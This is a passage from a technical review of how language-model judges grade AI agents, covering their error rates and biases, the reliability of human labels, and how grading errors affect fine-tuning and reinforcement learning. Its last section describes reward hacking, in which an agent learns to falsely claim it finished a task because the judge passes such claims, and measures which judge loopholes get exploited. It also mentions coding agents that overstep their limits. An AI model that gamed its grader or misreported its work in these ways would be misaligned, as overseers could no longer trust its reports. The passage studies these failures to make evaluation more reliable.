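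Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. Their tests with other models partly support this. On the first set, the full procedure with GPT-4o had a false positive rate of 0.36, a false negative rate of 0.12 and a kappa of 0.53. The WebVoyager judge with the same model did worse on all three measures, so the design reduced both kinds of error. But GPT-4o still passed 36% of the failures with the full procedure, and 34% when it scored rubrics written by GPT-5.2. The near-zero false positive rate therefore needed both the design and a strong model.

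A human expert designed the judge over three weeks and 32 experiments, producing about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same principles and code but no instructions, reached about 70% of the expert's quality in roughly a day. Claude mostly made small adjustments, while the expert's biggest gains came from general rules, such as treating minor flaws separately from critical failures. When Claude started from the expert's finished version, it found further improvements. But identical instructions could give a kappa anywhere from 0.64 to 0.71, so a small difference between versions is weak evidence that one is better.

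The false positive rate of 0.01 also calls for some caution. It amounts to less than one wrong pass per run, out of 59 failed attempts, and even a run with no wrong passes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The expert also used these 140 attempts to develop the verifier, which is therefore likely to do better on them than on new ones.

The 106 attempts are a harder test. Only about one in six succeeded, so even with a false positive rate of 0.08, the Universal Verifier's precision was a little over 60%, compared with about 99% on the first set. It was still much better than the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, whose precision on these attempts was under 25%.

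The choice of judge can change an agent's reported ability. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% under the original judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%.

### Checking one criterion at a time

A verdict on a whole task combines many smaller judgments. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* In their benchmark, RuVerBench, a judge receives an agent's output and a single criterion and answers yes or no. People labelled all 2,458 cases, which come from research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and coding trajectories averaging 49,400.

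The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing scores 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on research reports with 94.7 but scored 86.5 on coding, where GPT-5.4 was best with 89.4. The human annotators averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding against the final labels, so the best model in each area was about as accurate as the annotators.

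If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it grades all ten criteria of a rubric correctly in only 35% of attempts. A pass mark below 100% keeps some of these errors from changing the result, but it doesn't protect against an error on the most important criterion.

Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as full proof. In one simplified example, the criterion was that a coding assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to give the user a secret key but explained that a hidden rule forbade it. The judge passed this because the key stayed secret, even though the explanation revealed the rule. At other times, a judge added requirements that the criterion did not contain. GPT-5.4 was often too strict with coding trajectories but too lenient with research reports.

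Some common ways of saving money or improving accuracy had mixed results:

- Grading four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score on coding, often by ten points or more. On research reports, it made little difference.
- Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helped, but most of the benefit came within three to five votes. More votes cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time.
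- Telling the judge to be strict raised the coding score of one weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 11.8 points and lowered that of a stronger one, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2.

Coding trajectories are probably harder to judge partly because they are long. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 200 cases. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read a file it should not have. They had trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions throughout, because they had to track every action through a long log.

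Judges can also be far too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge decided whether agents had broken written policies. It reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. It flagged 121 of the 165 cases in which the agent had broken no policy, and missed only four real violations. The human annotators disagreed on just one case, so the policies were clear enough. A pipeline that used this judge as a filter would discard most of its good examples.

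Sometimes the record lacks the information a judge needs. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on plans for calling software tools. The judges scored whether each plan used the right tools, with the right inputs, in the right order, and covered the whole request. A program scored the same points by comparing the plan with a reference answer. When the requests were vague and the judges had no reference answer, each judge's agreement with the program's scores was between 77% and 82%, whether the judge was a small open model or a leading commercial one.

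Verma and colleagues call this a ceiling that larger models cannot overcome, but part of it may come from the test design. They made requests harder by making them vaguer, while keeping the same reference answer. A vague request can have several reasonable plans, so a judge that accepts a reasonable plan other than the reference counts as wrong.

Showing the judges the reference answer did not help all of them. GPT-5.4's agreement with the program fell by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, perhaps because they followed the reference too closely. Zheng and colleagues had found that reference solutions helped a lot in mathematics, where a problem usually has one right answer.

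### Checking one step at a time

A judge that could grade each step would be useful for training because it could show where a long trajectory went wrong. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang and colleagues split 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and compared judges with 67,264 human labels. For every step, each judge had to say which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

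The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers. The human scores come from experienced reviewers who labelled the same steps independently.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
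| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising finished work but far worse than them at judging whether a step helped or whether a subgoal was possible. People marked 15.3% of the labels as impossible, so a judge that called every subgoal possible would score about 46 on that question. The actual judge scored 61.9, which is closer to 46 than to human performance.

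More reasoning made this problem worse. Without explicit reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% as impossible and scored 67.5. At its highest reasoning setting, it marked only 5.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect the question is partly subjective, since a menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu, but the reviewers faced the same difficulty and still agreed well with the annotators.

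This weakness matters when models write the tasks, because some of those tasks are impossible. A judge that doesn't recognise an impossible task may fail an agent for stopping at the right moment. The low score on progress also means that rewards for individual steps would be much less reliable than verdicts on whether the agent reached a subgoal.

### Length, position and confident wording

Apart from any preference for its own writing, a judge may also react to features unrelated to whether the work is correct. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 such biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of chat answers for which people had already chosen the better one and gave the worse answer an irrelevant advantage. To test confident wording, for example, they had a model rewrite the worse answer to sound certain and the better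 one to sound hesitant. To test position, they put the worse answer first.

The table shows how often this turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Judge | Longer answer | First position | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 25.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 45.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 52.8% | 35.3% |
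| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 30.8% | 68.4% |

Stronger models were generally less biased, but a model that resisted one bias could be prone to another. Training a model as a judge did not protect it against bias. Prometheus 7B, an open model fine-tuned for grading, was the most easily swayed by confident wording.

Judges' verdicts also vary at random, so a changed verdict is not always evidence of bias. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, a loss of more than 21 points. The percentages in the table therefore exaggerate the bias of the strongest judges.

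All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests used short texts rather than trajectories. Position matters only when a judge compares two attempts, as in QUEST's scoring of research reports, and developers can check for its effect by swapping the order. The effects of length and tone are harder to remove when a judge grades agents, because the agent writes the reasoning and the final answer that the judge reads.

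### How reliable the human labels are

Annotators agree closely when the question is narrow and the evidence is complete. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria in RuVerBench because they were ambiguous or impossible to check. Two independent groups then gave the same answer for 90.4% of the remaining criteria, with a kappa of 0.81. In *OSWorld-Pro*, kappa ranged from 0.85 for whether a subgoal was possible to 0.99 for which subgoal the agent was working on.

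Agreement is lower for whole web tasks. The outside annotators in CUAVerifierBench agreed with each other on the outcome of 79.6% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.57. Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.58 on the same attempts.

That comparison depends on when the annotators gave their labels. They first judged each attempt without knowing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict with its reasons and could revise their labels. They changed 34 outcome labels, 33 of them towards the verifier's verdict. The better figures in the comparison use these later labels. Against the first labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it marked as failures 62% of the attempts that people had considered successful.

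The verifier may have found real mistakes that people had missed. One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, so the annotator trusted its choice until the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation that is wrong. Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts and counting how many they accept.

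Expert labels are open to dispute too. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and rejected 8. In one rejected attempt, the user asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened a listing with a phone screenshot. The expert applied the team's own guidelines, so some of the disagreement may be about how strict to be. Still, if a quarter of the "successes" in a benchmark are doubtful, a developer can learn very little from a difference of a few points between two judges.

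Some attempts may have no certain label. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently reviewed 150 attempts to decide whether the benchmark had scored them correctly and, if not, what had gone wrong, and they disagreed on 74. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 and a sample of the cases where the models had agreed. The reviewers could mark an attempt as "unclear" when the record did not contain enough evidence to decide. In such cases, a training pipeline that needs a reward of 0 or 1 must either assign an uncertain reward or discard the attempt.

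## How grading errors enter the data and the reward

Filtered fine-tuning trains only on attempts that the judge passes, so a false negative only removes a good example from the data. Reinforcement learning also trains on rejected attempts, so the same error makes the actions in a successful attempt less likely.

### What a filter lets through

The precision of filtered data depends on the agent's success rate, *s*, and the judge's error rates. The table shows what three judges would pass out of 10,000 attempts at two success rates. The judges are the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o (A), the same judge with GPT-5.2 (B) and the Universal Verifier (C). Rosset and colleagues measured their error rates on 140 web attempts.

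| Judge | FPR | FNR | Passed at *s* = 20% | Precision | Passed at *s* = 5% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.24 | 1,520 successes, 3,600 failures | 30% | 380 successes, 4,275 failures | 8% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1,120 successes, 800 failures | 58% | 280 successes, 950 failures | 23% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1,360 successes, 80 failures | 94% | 340 successes, 95 failures | 78% |

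Judge A finds the most real successes, but it also accepts more than twice as many failures as real successes. At a success rate of 20%, a developer who wants 1,000 real successes needs about 7,400 attempts with judge C, only about 12% more than the 6,600 needed with judge A.

Hard tasks need a stricter judge because there are more failures to let through. The ratio of successes to failures among the passed attempts is

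[*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [(1 − FNR) / FPR].

The first factor depends on the agent and its tasks, and the second depends on the judge. For a precision of 90%, their product must be at least 9. If the judge misses 32% of successes, as judge C does, its FPR can be at most 1.9% when the agent succeeds in 20% of attempts, but only 0.4% when it succeeds in 5%. To be 95% confident that the FPR is no higher than 0.4%, a developer would need about 750 hand-labelled failures, none of them wrongly passed. Rosset and colleagues' set contained 59 failures, too few to rule out an FPR of 5% for judge C. At that FPR, its precision on tasks with the 5% success rate would be 42% instead of 78%.

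The calculation also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on easy and hard tasks, which is probably too optimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. In one of them, a model that graded answers without a reference solution rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Filtering training data with such a model would discard many of the rare successes that would teach the agent most.

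### How much wrong data is too much

There is a theoretical answer for a very simple learner. In 2024, many researchers worried about model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on text written by other models. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter has to be to prevent it. They analysed a classifier that sorts examples into two classes and learns from machine-made labels, of which a share *p* is wrong. The filter keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, training breaks down at

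*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The classifier becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below this value and learns the exact opposite of the truth if *p* is above it.

In the terms used here, φ is 1 − FNR, ψ is FPR and *p* is 1 − *s*. With these substitutions, the breakdown occurs exactly where half of the filtered data are wrong. Avoiding it would require an agent that succeeds in more than 37% of its attempts with judge A, more than 15% with judge B, and more than 1.4% with judge C.

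Agents have no such sharp threshold at 50%. With two classes, every wrong label gives the same wrong answer, so a model learns that answer whenever most labels are wrong. Agents fail in many different ways, and a failed attempt usually contains some useful steps. The Agent-as-Annotators student, for example, gained 6 points from its teacher's attempts even without a filter. For agents too, an imperfect filter can be good enough, and how good it must be depends on their success rate.

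Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model can be worse at selecting training data. They had Llama-2 write news summaries and trained a new model on a selection of them. The new model did worse when the stronger Llama-3 made the selection than when Llama-2 selected from its own summaries. Developers therefore have to measure how well a judge selects rather than infer it from the judge's other abilities.

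### From verdicts to rewards

In the earlier example of eight attempts at the cereal task, the two that the judge passed scored +0.75 and the rest −0.25. Suppose two attempts succeeded, but the judge passed only one of them, along with an attempt that stopped at the cart. The other success then scores −0.25, the same as the attempts that the judge correctly failed.

Over many such groups, training still moves in the right direction if successes earn more than failures on average. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a failed one with probability FPR. The difference between them is

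*J* = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which statisticians call Youden's index. The agent's expected reward is

*s*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *s*)FPR = FPR + *J* × *s*.

The FPR term is the same for good and bad attempts, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves the correct signal multiplied by *J*. In a large group, a success scores (1 − *s*)*J* on average and a failure scores −*sJ*. With a perfect judge, these scores would be 1 − *s* and −*s*.

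*J* is 0.31 for judge A, 0.46 for judge B and 0.67 for judge C. At *J* = 0, a judge passes successes and failures at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information. Below zero, it passes failures at a higher rate than successes, and training makes the agent worse. The same threshold applies to filtering, because the passed attempts contain a larger share of successes than all attempts do only if *J* is above zero.

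Group relative policy optimization then divides the scores by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the judge passes a share *q* of all attempts, the standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and the average gap between a success and a failure becomes *J*/σ. When the agent succeeds in 20% of attempts, the gap is 2.5 with a perfect judge, 1.9 with judge C, 1.2 with judge B and 0.6 with judge A. The gap is so small with judge A because it passes about half of all attempts, and most of those it passes are failures. These wrong passes increase the standard deviation without adding information.

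Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to work out how the share of failed attempts, *p*, changes during training. In the simplest case, with learning rate η,

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines whether failures become rarer or more common. If *J* is above zero, the failures eventually disappear, and noise in the judge affects only how long this takes. Rad and colleagues estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps.

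That conclusion assumes that training continues for as long as necessary and that only the reward influences the model. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a lower *J* permanently raises the agent's failure rate. The formula also assumes that a judge's mistakes depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, not on what the agent did or wrote.

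### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They got the true verdicts from unit tests, which run a program and check its output, and then flipped some of those verdicts at random. After two passes through the training data, they tested the model on 594 other problems. The table gives the share it solved on its first try, averaged over five runs.

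| FPR | FNR | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The formula correctly predicts the turning point but not the speed of change. A *J* of −0.1 should have made the model worse only slowly, but the model lost almost all of its ability, while a *J* of 0.3 raised the score by no more than 3.2 points. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero even if they were on the right track. The runs also ended too early to show whether models trained with noise would have caught up, so the claim that noise changes only the speed remains a prediction.

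Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training tolerated more noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises and tested it on 90 others. Without noise, its programs passed 89.0% of the unit tests late in training. The loss was under 1 point with 20% noise and 2 points with 30%. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The damage was clear from 40% noise, where the best score was about 8 points lower. At 50% it was 30 points lower.

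The type of noise explains much of this tolerance. In the main experiment, a single random decision flipped the verdicts on all 16 attempts at a problem. A flipped group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but at 20% noise four groups are intact for every flipped one, so on average 60% of the correct signal survives. A real judge misgrades individual attempts, which scrambles the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of attempts individually, the best score was 86.4% (based on only two runs), compared with 89.1% when they flipped 10% of whole groups and 90.0% without noise.

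Part of the improvement also did not come from the verdicts. At 50% noise the verdicts contain no information, yet the model's best score was 59.9%, up from 48.7% before training. The noise did not affect a penalty for answers without a proper code block, so the model could still learn the format.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score fell to 65.2% by the end of training. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. This lower precision may have caused the poorer training, but it may also have resulted from it. Each judge graded only the policy it was training, and a policy that succeeds less often lowers its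 judge's precision even if the judge's error rates stay the same. There was also only one run per judge.

Tolerance of wrong rewards varies a great deal between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard maths test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, against 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. This difference matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on maths. Maths problems like these have short answers that a program can grade correctly, unlike most agent tasks.

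### Errors that stay with a task

A random grading error on one attempt is unlikely to recur on the next, so these errors average out, but a wrong success criterion gives the same wrong result every time the agent tries the task. Pipelines in which a model writes the criteria will produce many of these repeated errors, and the random-noise experiments don't cover them.

Earlier work had reported that a maths model learned almost as well from an answer key in which every answer was wrong as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that key and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right, often written in a different form from the official answer. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower than one trained on a correct key, and no better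 than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The wrong answers in this key were mistakes the same base model had made, so the policy was likely to produce them and be rewarded. The damage grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Several training methods meant to tolerate noise did no better than the standard method. Some of them correct the reward using the judge's known error rates, but assume that errors occur at random.

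Zhu and Kang then studied human errors. They reviewed 600 examples from a dataset of questions and matching database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Other persistent errors were nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines unit tests that pass some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training on these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

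Consistent false negatives can also do little harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a checker that rejected correct answers written in a common formula format. The models stopped using that format and then learned about as well as usual. Consistent false positives did far more damage when the models could learn to trigger them.

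### Judges of phone agents

Gupta and Joshi found no research on how grading errors affect agent training. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* provides some evidence, because it measured the accuracy of a set of judges and then used three of them to train agents.

The MobileJudgeBench benchmark contains 931 attempts by four agents at 289 tasks in 59 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the attempts, with two to four people on each. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. By these labels, 52.8% of the attempts succeeded.

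The team combined six judging methods with five language models to make 30 judges, which graded 76.4% to 90.9% of the attempts correctly. The most accurate judge used the team's simple baseline method, which shows a model the actions and up to 48 screenshots and asks for a verdict. With GPT-5-mini, this method scored 90.8% and used about 3,500 tokens per attempt. The closest competing method scored 90.6% with 21,900 tokens. WebJudge, which rates every screenshot separately, scored 87.6% and used 20 times as many tokens as the baseline.

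Rosset and colleagues had attributed their verifier's advantage to careful design. The two results are compatible, because only 12 of the 931 phone attempts had more than 48 screenshots. A judge can look at every screenshot in a short attempt, so an elaborate procedure for finding the decisive ones adds little.

The choice of model affected which errors a judge made. With GPT-5-mini, at least four of the five older methods misjudged 48 attempts, and 30 of these errors were false negatives. In a typical case, the agent created a folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges failed it because the last screenshot did not show the folder. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78 such errors, and 71 were false positives. The judges often missed a condition, for example by accepting any car park when the user had asked for the nearest one.

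Two of the judge models came from the same families as two of the agents, so the researchers could test whether judges favour agents from their own family. Some agents' failures are harder for any judge to spot, so comparing false positive rates (FPRs) directly would be misleading. Instead, the researchers calculated how much each of these two judges' FPR on its own family's failures differed from its FPR on other agents' failures, then subtracted the same difference for the other four judge models. Across all six methods, the Qwen judge was 8.8 points harsher on its own family. The GPT-5-mini judge was 2.1 points more lenient, but the 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +7.8. With the baseline method alone, GPT-5-mini was 11.0 points more lenient towards its own family, with an interval from 0.8 to 21.0. This last estimate is weak evidence of favouritism because it comes from 56 failed attempts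 and is one of four comparisons.

In the training experiment, the team trained four versions of UI-TARS-7B-SFT, an open model that operates screens, on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark with a code checker for each task. The versions differed only in their reward. One version's reward came from the code checkers, and the other three got theirs from the baseline method, each with a different model. The code checkers graded the final tests of all four.

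The error rates and *J* in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall on the benchmark's 205 AndroidWorld attempts, 78 of which succeeded. "Best" is the highest score among the versions of the agent saved during training, and "final" is the last version's score.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | *J* | Best, easy tasks | Best, all 116 tasks | Final, all 116 tasks |
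|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code checker | 94.6% | 1% | 13% | 0.86 | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 9% | 6% | 0.85 | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 3% | 24% | 0.72 | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 14% | 6% | 0.79 | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate judges trained better agents, but the code checker had an unfair advantage because it was used both to train its agent and to score the final test. If the checker wrongly rejects a certain kind of success, the agent learns to avoid it and loses nothing in the test. The researchers therefore treat 54.6% as an upper bound. The advantage may also explain why the checker's agent scored so much higher than GPT-5-mini's, even though the two judges have almost the same *J*.

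GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges but made opposite errors. GPT-5.2 rarely passes a failure, and the agent trained with it did 2.7 points better on the easy tasks, even though GPT-5.2 has the lower *J*. The researchers call this result suggestive because it depends on picking the best saved version of each agent. The final versions had identical scores on the full set of tasks. The reported computing time also corresponds to a single training run for each reward, and the three random seeds behind each score vary only the test, so a second training run could easily reverse the 2.7-point gap.

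Dividing *J* by the spread of the rewards (σ) brings the theory closer to these results. If the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, *J*/σ is 2.2 for the code checker, 1.95 for GPT-5-mini, 1.90 for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 for Qwen, which matches the order of the best scores. At a success rate of 40%, GPT-5.2 and Qwen are about equal. With only four runs, this match could be a coincidence.

### Do false positives cost more than false negatives?

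For filtered fine-tuning, false positives usually matter more than false negatives. At a success rate of 20%, removing all of judge A's false negatives would raise its precision only from 30% to 36%, while halving its false positives would raise it to 46%.

Researchers often repeat the claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives in reinforcement learning, but there is little evidence for it when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi state that false positives do more harm at equal *J* and cite one study, by Rad and colleagues. The evidence in that study is a pair of runs at *J* = 0.3, where the model trained with only false negatives solved 16.0% of problems and the one trained with only false positives solved 14.6%.

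Rad and colleagues' formula predicts such a gap, but only while most attempts fail. At the model's initial success rate of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning should be 2.3 times as fast in the first case. The two speeds are equal at a success rate of 50%, and above that the model should learn faster from the judge that makes only false positives. The paper links its result to a different part of the theory, the speed at which the last failures disappear. That part favours the judge without false negatives, the opposite of what the experiment found.

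Small groups narrow the gap as well. A judge that rejects 70% of successes passes hardly any attempts when successes are rare. If every problem had a success rate of 12.8%, about 73% of groups of eight attempts would contain no passed attempt, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but they explain that their design cannot separate the effects of the two. It applied each kind of error to a whole group of attempts at once, turning either all the failures into passes or all the successes into failures. Every attempt in the group then gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group, so swapping the two rates makes no difference.

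How strict a judge should be therefore depends on both the training method and the agent's success rate. In the phone study, for example, the six methods with GPT-5-mini can vote on each attempt. Requiring three votes for a pass gives an FPR of about 12% and an FNR of 7%, while requiring five lowers the FPR to about 4% and raises the FNR to 33%. For filtering attempts at tasks with a 5% success rate, the stricter rule is clearly better, with a precision of 48% instead of 30%. At that success rate it is also slightly better for reinforcement learning, with a *J*/σ of 2.5 instead of 2.2. When the agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, the lenient rule is better for reinforcement learning, with a *J*/σ of 1.6 instead of 1.4.

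False negatives also do harm that these formulas leave out. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a maths model reached 51.8% with an ordinary rule-based checker and 54.5% after the researchers corrected the checker's false negatives. An agent may also change its behaviour to avoid rejection. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

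## How an agent in training exploits the judge's errors

A judge passes some kinds of failed attempts much more often than others, and an agent can learn to produce those kinds. The reward then rises while the agent's real performance stalls or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. The formulas for random errors don't account for this because they assume that a judge is equally likely to pass any failed attempt.

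### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose an agent tries the cereal task eight times and fails every time. In seven attempts it gets lost on the site, and the judge fails them. In the eighth it stops at the cart but reports that it has bought the cereal, and the judge passes it. The group's average reward is 0.125, so before rescaling the eighth attempt scores +0.875 and each of the others −0.125. Training makes everything in the eighth attempt more likely, including the false report. In the next round the agent may make the same claim twice, and each time the judge passes it, training makes the claim more likely again. Random errors don't build up like this, because the attempts they reward have nothing in common.

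Training makes a behavior more common only if the judge passes it more often than the agent's average attempt at the same task. If the judge passes 60% of false reports but only 20% of all attempts, false reports score above average and become more common. If the agent usually succeeds and the judge passes 65% of all attempts, the same false reports score below average and become rarer.

The number of tasks a flaw works on also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased when the same flaw worked across many prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so nothing learned on one prompt could carry over to another. This may explain why the gaps in unit tests described in the previous section did so little harm. Each set of tests accepts different wrong programs, whereas a judge that accepts confident reports too readily will do so on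 every task.

### The exposure score

A policy can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes makes the mistake that the judge passes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a single number. If the policy writes *N* responses per training step, then

exposure = *N* × propensity × FPR.

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that fit a given pattern, and FPR here is the share of those responses that the judge passes. Exposure is therefore the expected number of false rewards that the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

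With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and has a false positive rate (FPR) of 60% receives about 3.1 false rewards per step. A pattern that makes up 0.5% of responses and has an FPR of 90% receives about 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as the worse flaw, but training reinforces the first more than two and a half times as often.

To test the score, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. Earlier studies had identified 14 kinds of answer that judges sometimes accept even though they contain no real mathematics. Some are little more than punctuation, and others merely assert that the answer is correct. The team measured how often each judge accepted each kind on 471 problems.

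The policy produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the team seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data. The team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so a pattern's frequency did not depend on how often judges accepted it. The team then measured each version's propensities and recorded the exposure scores before reinforcement learning began.

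The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of accepted wrong answers rose by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of FPR and propensity. That pattern had the highest FPR in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

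In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time a pattern needed to take over. The patterns that took over had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then.

The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. The team therefore ran six more from new starting points, each with only two seeded patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted a different winner from FPR alone or propensity alone, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

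Exposure has a smaller advantage over FPR in predicting whether a pattern will take over at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exploited patterns had higher exposure than unexploited ones in 97% of comparisons, and higher FPR in 94%. A developer who can only audit the judge can therefore still learn a good deal about which patterns an agent will exploit.

### Hard problems and accurate judges

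Lyu and colleagues used hard problems, which the starting model had solved in one or two of eight tries, and easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread even with exposures as high as 9.4.

The group comparison explains this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges passed about 20% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. A false reward on a hard problem is often the only reward in its group, and it had about 2.6 times the effect of a false reward on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference. If the same holds for agents, the risk is greatest on long tasks at which they rarely succeed, which are also the tasks developers most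 need to train them on.

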